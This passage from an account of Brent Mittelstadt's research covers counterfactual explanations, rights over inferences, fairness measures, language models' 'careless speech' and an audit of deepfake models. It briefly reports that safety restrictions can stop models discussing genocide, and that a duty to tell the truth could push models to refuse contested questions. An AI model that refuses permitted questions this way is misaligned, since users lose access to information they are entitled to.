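| Earn £8,000 more and owe £2,000 less | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 |

The paper's distance favours the single change in income, which the bank can explain in one sentence. Squaring would favour the mixture, because small changes would add very little to the distance, so spreading the adjustment over several items would reduce the total. With hundreds of items, the woman might get a useless list of hundreds of tiny changes.

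Wachter and colleagues tried the method on two small neural networks. One predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With plain squared distances, some answers were nonsense, including a value of 0.3 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1, and an earlier grade average of 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7.

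With the recommended distance, and with race limited to the two values it could take, the counterfactuals were short and did not change earlier grades. A white student with an above-average prediction would have had an average one if his or her exam score had been 34 instead of 39. For both black students, the counterfactual raised the exam score and changed their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, although the same network had made their predictions. A counterfactual can therefore show that a decision depended on race, but it can't rule this out by leaving race unchanged.

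The other network estimated the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage from eight items, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3, while another woman's counterfactual involved both glucose and insulin. The two tests show that a computer can find short counterfactuals for small networks. The authors didn't test whether applicants or patients understand these counterfactuals or make better choices because of them.

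Other researchers were trying to explain complicated programs with simpler models that behave similarly near a person's own case. Wachter and colleagues used a curve to show how this could mislead. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of the curve may slope upwards, while one fitted to a longer stretch around the same point slopes downwards. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter widened the argument with ideas from philosophy and the social sciences. They thought simplified models were useful to experts, who can learn where the models are unreliable. Non-experts more often want to know why one thing happened and not another, and a counterfactual answers that question directly.

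### Objections and use by companies

A decision usually has several counterfactual explanations. The bank could truthfully tell the woman that earning £10,000 more would have changed its decision, or that paying off £10,000 of debt would have. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people a varied set of these explanations. But if the bank chooses the set, it can leave out a factor that would embarrass it.

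Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) criticised this power in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, and questioned whether the spread of the data is enough to compare different kinds of change. In the example, earning £10,000 more is half as far away as paying off £10,000, but paying off the debt would be much easier for a woman with savings and a fixed salary.

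Some suggested changes are impossible, such as becoming younger, and others have side effects. The woman might earn more by changing career, but the program might then mark her down for having just started a job. The method ignores such connections and treats each item as independent. The authors defended this by arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build, and that people don't need one to spot errors in their data. That is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check records, but a weaker defence of using them as advice. The advice may also go out of date when the bank updates its program. The authors suggested that a bank could promise the loan to anyone who met the stated condition within a set time.

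A counterfactual also doesn't show that the decision was justified. The woman learns that a higher income would have got her the loan, but not whether income is a good guide to repayment or whether £25,000 is a sensible threshold. A bank with an absurd rule could still give her an accurate counterfactual. The authors accepted that counterfactuals can't provide the statistical evidence needed to test a system for bias, and that some situations call for a fuller account of how the system works.

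Reports that Google and other companies have adopted the method are true only in a limited sense. When Google announced its What-If Tool in September 2018, it described a button that compares a data point with the most similar one that gets a different prediction. The tool finds an existing record, whereas the paper's method computes a new one. DiCE, free software from Microsoft researchers and a colleague, is closer to the paper's method. It generates several varied counterfactuals and lets the user rule out changes to items such as age. Both tools are mainly for people who build or check AI systems. The paper called for explanations to the people a company turns down, but a company can use either tool without giving them any.

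### The right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt considered whether inferences about people are justified. Suppose the bank buys data on the woman's shopping and infers that she will soon lose her job. The shopping data are accurate, so a right to correct false data doesn't help her, and nobody can yet say whether the prediction is true. They argued that the GDPR gives people much weaker rights over inferences than over other personal data, and called inferences "economy class" data. European judges had mostly used data protection law to check the data that go into an analysis rather than the conclusions.

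The proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which damage someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify even though an important decision depends on them. The organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The bank would therefore have to justify predicting a job loss from shopping records and using that prediction in lending, and show how often such predictions come true. The woman could later challenge the inference as unreasonable.

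Regulators could check the figures on reliability fairly easily. Deciding what makes data or an inference "acceptable" is harder, and the bank would be the first to judge its own case. Mittelstadt's criticism of vague AI principles also applies to the word "reasonable", and regulators and courts would have to build up precedents. The proposal has an answer to Loi and Christen's doubts about protection against inferences, because it lets an organisation draw any inference it can justify.

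Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains the right, but they achieve some of its aims in other ways. In the Austrian case, the CJEU noted that the GDPR's duty to inform people covers personal data that an organisation generates itself, and that the customer could use her right of access to get the credit profile behind the refusal. This gives her a better chance of discovering an inference and disputing it. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require suppliers of high-risk systems for uses such as credit and hiring to meet standards of accuracy and data quality. But neither law gives her a general right to make the bank justify its choice of data and its conclusions about her before it uses them.

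## Fairness between groups and truth in language models

A bank could explain every rejection clearly and still turn down far more women than men. Applicants would not notice, because each knows only their own result. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell therefore turned to differences between groups, and asked how a court could detect them and what a developer should do about them.

### Why a program can't settle what is fair

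EU law forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. For example, a workplace ban on beards applies to every man but shuts out Sikhs who keep theirs for religious reasons.

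Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that European law doesn't supply the number engineers would like to test a program against, such as a maximum gap between the acceptance rates of men and women. Judges decide in each case whom to compare with whom, how large a disadvantage has to be, which evidence to admit and whether the justification is good enough. Legislators left these questions open so that courts could consider the kind of harm and the history of the country. The three researchers called this approach "contextual equality" and thought it worth keeping. A programmer who wrote a fixed threshold into the code would be making a political choice that belongs to the courts.

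But judges have often relied on common sense, which works less well for algorithms. It is easy to see why a rule against part-time workers might hurt women, but much harder to see whom a program disadvantages when it combines hundreds of items of data. The people it rejects may never suspect discrimination. The authors wanted a standard piece of statistical evidence that could start an investigation without deciding the case.

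When courts did use statistics, they sometimes asked whether the protected group made up most of the people who lost out. This test comes from sex discrimination cases, where the two groups are about the same size, and it protects minorities badly. If a company with 100 white and 10 black employees denies a bonus to all 10 black employees and to 10 white employees, black employees are not a majority of those who lost out. Mittelstadt and his co-authors preferred to compare a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of the people who do well. In this example, black employees are 50% of those without a bonus and 0% of those with one, which makes the disparity obvious.

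### Conditional demographic disparity

Even this comparison can mislead when groups apply for different things. At a hypothetical university, department A has 100 male and 20 female applicants and accepts 80% of them. Department B has 20 male and 100 female applicants and accepts 20% of them.

| | Men accepted | Men rejected | Women accepted | Women rejected | Women's share of acceptances | Women's share of rejections |
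|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 17% | 17% |
| Department B | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80 | 83% | 83% |
| Both | 84 | 36 | 36 | 84 | 30% | 70% |

Across the university, women make up 70% of rejections and 30% of acceptances, which looks like discrimination. Within each department, women make up the same share of rejections as of acceptances, because men and women have the same chance of getting in.

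Conditional demographic disparity is the gap between women's share of the rejections and their share of the acceptances within a comparable subgroup, here a department. For a subgroup R, call these shares D<sub>R</sub> and A<sub>R</sub>. The subgroup shows a disparity against women if D<sub>R</sub> is larger than A<sub>R</sub>. In the example, the two are equal in both departments. To get one result for a whole university, the authors averaged the departments' shares and gave more weight to departments with more applicants. A court that looked at dozens of subgroups separately would probably find a gap in some of them by chance.

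The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders had proposed the underlying test in 2013. Wachter and colleagues connected it with European case law and recommended reporting the size of the gap instead of a pass or a fail. They illustrated the test with a famous case from the University of California, Berkeley, which had accepted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. In published figures for six departments, women made up 46% of rejections and 32% of acceptances. Women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most people, and once Wachter and colleagues took the department into account, women made up 40% of rejections and 42% of acceptances, a small difference in their favour.

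A gap of zero doesn't prove that the invented university is fair. Applicants chose their departments, but the university decided how many places each department had. If it keeps department B small because it thinks less of the subjects women choose, sorting applicants by department hides the problem. An employer that rarely promotes women could likewise make a pay gap disappear by comparing only people in the same grade. The authors left judges to decide which conditions are legitimate, how large a gap is too large, and whether something else justifies it. The choice of conditions therefore matters a lot, and a company that tests its own software makes that choice before any judge does.

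The Oxford Internet Institute says that products from Google, Amazon and Microsoft use Mittelstadt's work, but it doesn't specify which work each product uses. SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's tool for checking machine-learning systems for bias, offers conditional demographic disparity as one of its measures. The customer chooses the variable that defines the subgroups, and the software calculates the disparity whether or not a court would accept that choice.

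*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) sorted existing fairness measures by how they treat inequality already in the data. Suppose a firm used to promote 30 of every 100 men and 10 of every 100 women, partly out of prejudice. A program that copied those decisions perfectly would make no errors for either sex, so a measure that compares error rates would show no difference between them. A measure that compares promotion rates would show the gap between 30% and 10%. The paper called the first kind of measure "bias preserving" and the second "bias transforming". Because EU law aims at equal opportunity in practice as well as equal treatment, the three authors wanted developers to justify relying on error rates alone.

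Mittelstadt's 2025 Equinet guide to the AI Act is for the equality bodies that would have to find such cases. They can't wait for complaints from people who don't know they have lost out. Article 77 of the Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation that companies must keep on high-risk systems. But for hiring and credit systems, companies don't have to keep most of this documentation until December 2027.

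### Levelling down

Closing a gap in results between groups can do harm. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticised methods that make groups equal by worsening results for the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. Philosophers call this "levelling down".

Suppose a screening program finds 90 of every 100 cancers in white patients and 70 of every 100 in black patients. A hospital could make the rates equal by finding only 70 of every 100 in each group. It would then miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in white patients and find no more in black patients.

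Nobody would choose this openly, but a computer can move towards it if it is told to close the gap while losing as little overall accuracy as possible. A screening program typically gives each patient a score and recommends a scan above some cut-off. Its predictions are least certain for patients near the cut-off, so changing their results reduces accuracy only slightly. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means scanning more borderline black patients and fewer borderline white patients, which might produce 80 in both groups. Black patients benefit from the extra scans they receive, but not from the scans that white patients lose.

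The authors ran introductory examples from two widely used free toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on records of income and credit. Both narrowed the gap between men and women partly by worsening results for the group that had been doing better. Standard fairness reports give only the size of the gap, so a user wouldn't see this. The authors also cited image recognition research by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the detection rate for every group. The evidence shows that ordinary methods level down, but not how often companies use the resulting programs on real people.

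As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed "minimum rate constraints". The hospital might require the program to find at least 85 of every 100 cancers in each group. White patients are already above the minimum, so the developer has no reason to make their results worse. The developer lowers the cut-off for black patients and accepts that more people without cancer will have unnecessary scans. Better training data might also help if the program learned mostly from white patients' records.

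They tried the idea on American census data and raised women's rate of favourable decisions to the men's level without changing the men's rate. This reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did. They plotted the results for the same data they had used to set the cut-offs, because new data would have made the graphs harder to read. The test therefore shows that levelling up is possible, but is weaker evidence of how well it would work on new people. Separate cut-offs for men and women could also raise a question of direct discrimination, and someone still has to justify a minimum of 85 rather than 80 or 95. They wanted people to argue about that number for each use, rather than accept whatever was mathematically convenient.

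Some philosophers hold that equality is good in itself, so a hospital that finds 70 cancers in each group is better in at least one respect. In machine learning, Matthias Kuppler and colleagues defended equal error rates because they saw no obvious reason why some people should deserve more errors than others. The reply is that a missed cancer harms the patient no matter how many other patients' cancers are missed. Most egalitarians also care about welfare, and would not accept 20 more missed cancers to make the groups' results equal.

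Arguments from the effects of equality are more persuasive. A college that spends most of its sports budget on men's teams probably can't afford to match that spending on women's teams, so it has to cut the men's share to make them equal. Levelling down can also be a protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could hold back a program that worked well only for the majority, to force the company to improve it. But equal treatment can express contempt. Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them.

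The authors' argument is strongest for goods like an accurate diagnosis, which one patient can receive without taking it from another. If a university has ten places, giving one more to a woman means giving one fewer to a man, and setting a minimum rate doesn't change that. The authors accept a loss to one group when it is necessary to help another.

A program can also make fair decisions that its owner has no right to make. Mittelstadt and Jake Stone discussed this problem in a paper on the legitimacy of automated decisions. For example, a council's program might allocate housing accurately and without bias, but residents could still ask who authorised the council to let a program decide.

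### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Mittelstadt's work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, concerns the accuracy of their output. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argued that the companies providing these models should have such a duty. Wachter and Mittelstadt were joint first authors and tossed a coin to decide the order of their names.

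They used the term "careless speech" for answers that a reasonable reader would take as fact but that are subtly wrong, incomplete or one-sided, hide their uncertainty, or lack proper references. In August 2023, for instance, ChatGPT wrote a pirate-style biography of Mittelstadt and got his birthplace wrong. That December, Microsoft's Bing gave reasons for an indictment of Boris Johnson that never happened, and linked to a newspaper article that didn't support the claim. They worried less about blunders like Bing's than about small errors that only an expert would notice.

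They traced these errors to the way companies build the models. A model learns to predict the next words from a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, so it tends to repeat what people have written most often. Companies then adjust it using the judgements of human raters, who may prefer answers that sound confident. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The authors thought the word didn't quite fit, because companies do train models towards truth, among other aims. They also stressed that the carelessness is in the companies' decisions, since a model can't care about anything.

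The immediate harm is that someone believes something false. Over time, common views may crowd out minority accounts of history, and new models may pick up errors when companies train them on text that older models produced. Each instance may be too small for anyone to sue over, as with pollution.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors found no general duty to tell the truth in EU law, only limited duties in fields such as science, education and archives. The AI Act requires chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but that disclosure doesn't show whether an answer is true. The most useful precedent came from Germany, where Google's autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a businessman's name, though he had no connection with either. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2013, reasoning that users expect the suggestions to have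 some real connection with the name. Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once it knew of a violation and prevent similar ones. The precedent is narrow because it concerned damage to a person's reputation, which most careless speech doesn't cause.

The proposed duty is only to minimise careless speech, because the authors thought models of this design could never avoid it entirely. Companies would have to make their models follow reliable sources more closely and represent a wider range of those sources. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter said that current incentives favour limiting companies' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful. The authors compared truth with public goods such as health and the environment, which the law already protects by restricting business.

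An obvious objection is that someone would have to decide what is true. Mittelstadt and his co-authors replied that no company or public body should be the "sole arbiter of truth", and wanted open, democratic processes instead. They relied on Habermas, as Mittelstadt had in his thesis, for the idea that people test claims by giving reasons and answering objections. This idea suits rules about how a model presents its claims. A regulator could check whether a model gives sources and reports disagreement about, say, the causes of the First World War, without ruling on the causes. But they admitted that reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer is careless speech, so a regulator fining a company for a particular answer would still have to take sides.

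The duty could also restrict free expression. A company afraid of penalties might make its model refuse contested questions, which would reduce users' access to information. The authors themselves warn that existing safety restrictions can stop models from discussing genocide and other violence against ethnic groups. A duty that covered only how a model presents evidence would carry less of this risk than one that punished false answers.

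The paper's examples come from 2023 systems, and some of its technical claims are out of date. It said many models could not cite real sources, but chatbots that search the web are now common. Searching doesn't remove the problem, since Bing had searched the web before it invented the indictment. The paper also recommended "zero-shot translation", in which a user gives the model a reliable text and asks it to summarise or convert that text without relying on what it learned in training.

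### The audit of deepfake models

Some people use AI to create falsehoods on purpose. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted downloadable models, each made to produce realistic images of a particular real person. To make one, a user trains a small add-on to a general image generator on photographs of the person. The generator's weights stay fixed, which saves memory and time. According to online guides, about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a powerful home computer were enough.

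The researchers first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" by its creator on Civitai, a website where people share image models. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total since November 2022. One user had uploaded 975 of them. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

They then searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, for versions of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. After removing little-used models and copies, they labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,080 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of these depicted women. Civitai hosted around 1,880 of the deepfake models and Hugging Face fewer than 200.

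Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. They judged a model's purpose from its name, tags and description, and the person's gender from the name. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but far fewer had an explicit one such as "nude", perhaps because creators were avoiding the site's rules. The audit is therefore good evidence of how easy these models were to get, but weaker evidence of how many sexual images people made with them. It also left out models that people share privately.

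Hugging Face's rules prohibited depicting people without their consent, but the site seemed to act mainly on complaints. Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages without clearly banning models that could produce them, so a creator could upload such a model with harmless sample pictures. The audit recommended requiring proof of consent before hosting a model of a real person, and banning the small group of users who upload the most. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse images, which suggests that websites can enforce such rules. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the wider technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, cites the audit.

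### Public views on AI

In his interview with the University of Oxford, Mittelstadt called ChatGPT "a very unreliable research assistant" and said he always checks what it gives him. He wants rules that limit AI to specified uses, or at least to uses that fit society's values and long-standing laws. He thinks AI should not be shaped only by private companies' aims. This is in line with his 2019 argument that companies' statements of principle are not enough.

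He also thinks it is dangerous to attribute human traits to language models, because they have no morals or intentions except those that people "programme into them", which may include prejudices. Users may assume that a chatbot that seems human means well, and then check its answers less carefully. "Programme" is a loose word, since according to his own paper on truth, much of a model's behaviour comes from text that nobody checked.

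In the same paper, Wachter and colleagues complained in passing that AI companies and the media describe models with words such as "understanding" while also warning of future sentience and "existential risks". They worried that such talk encourages people to trust what the models tell them, while the disclaimers about errors are easy to miss. The remark does not address how likely an AI catastrophe is.
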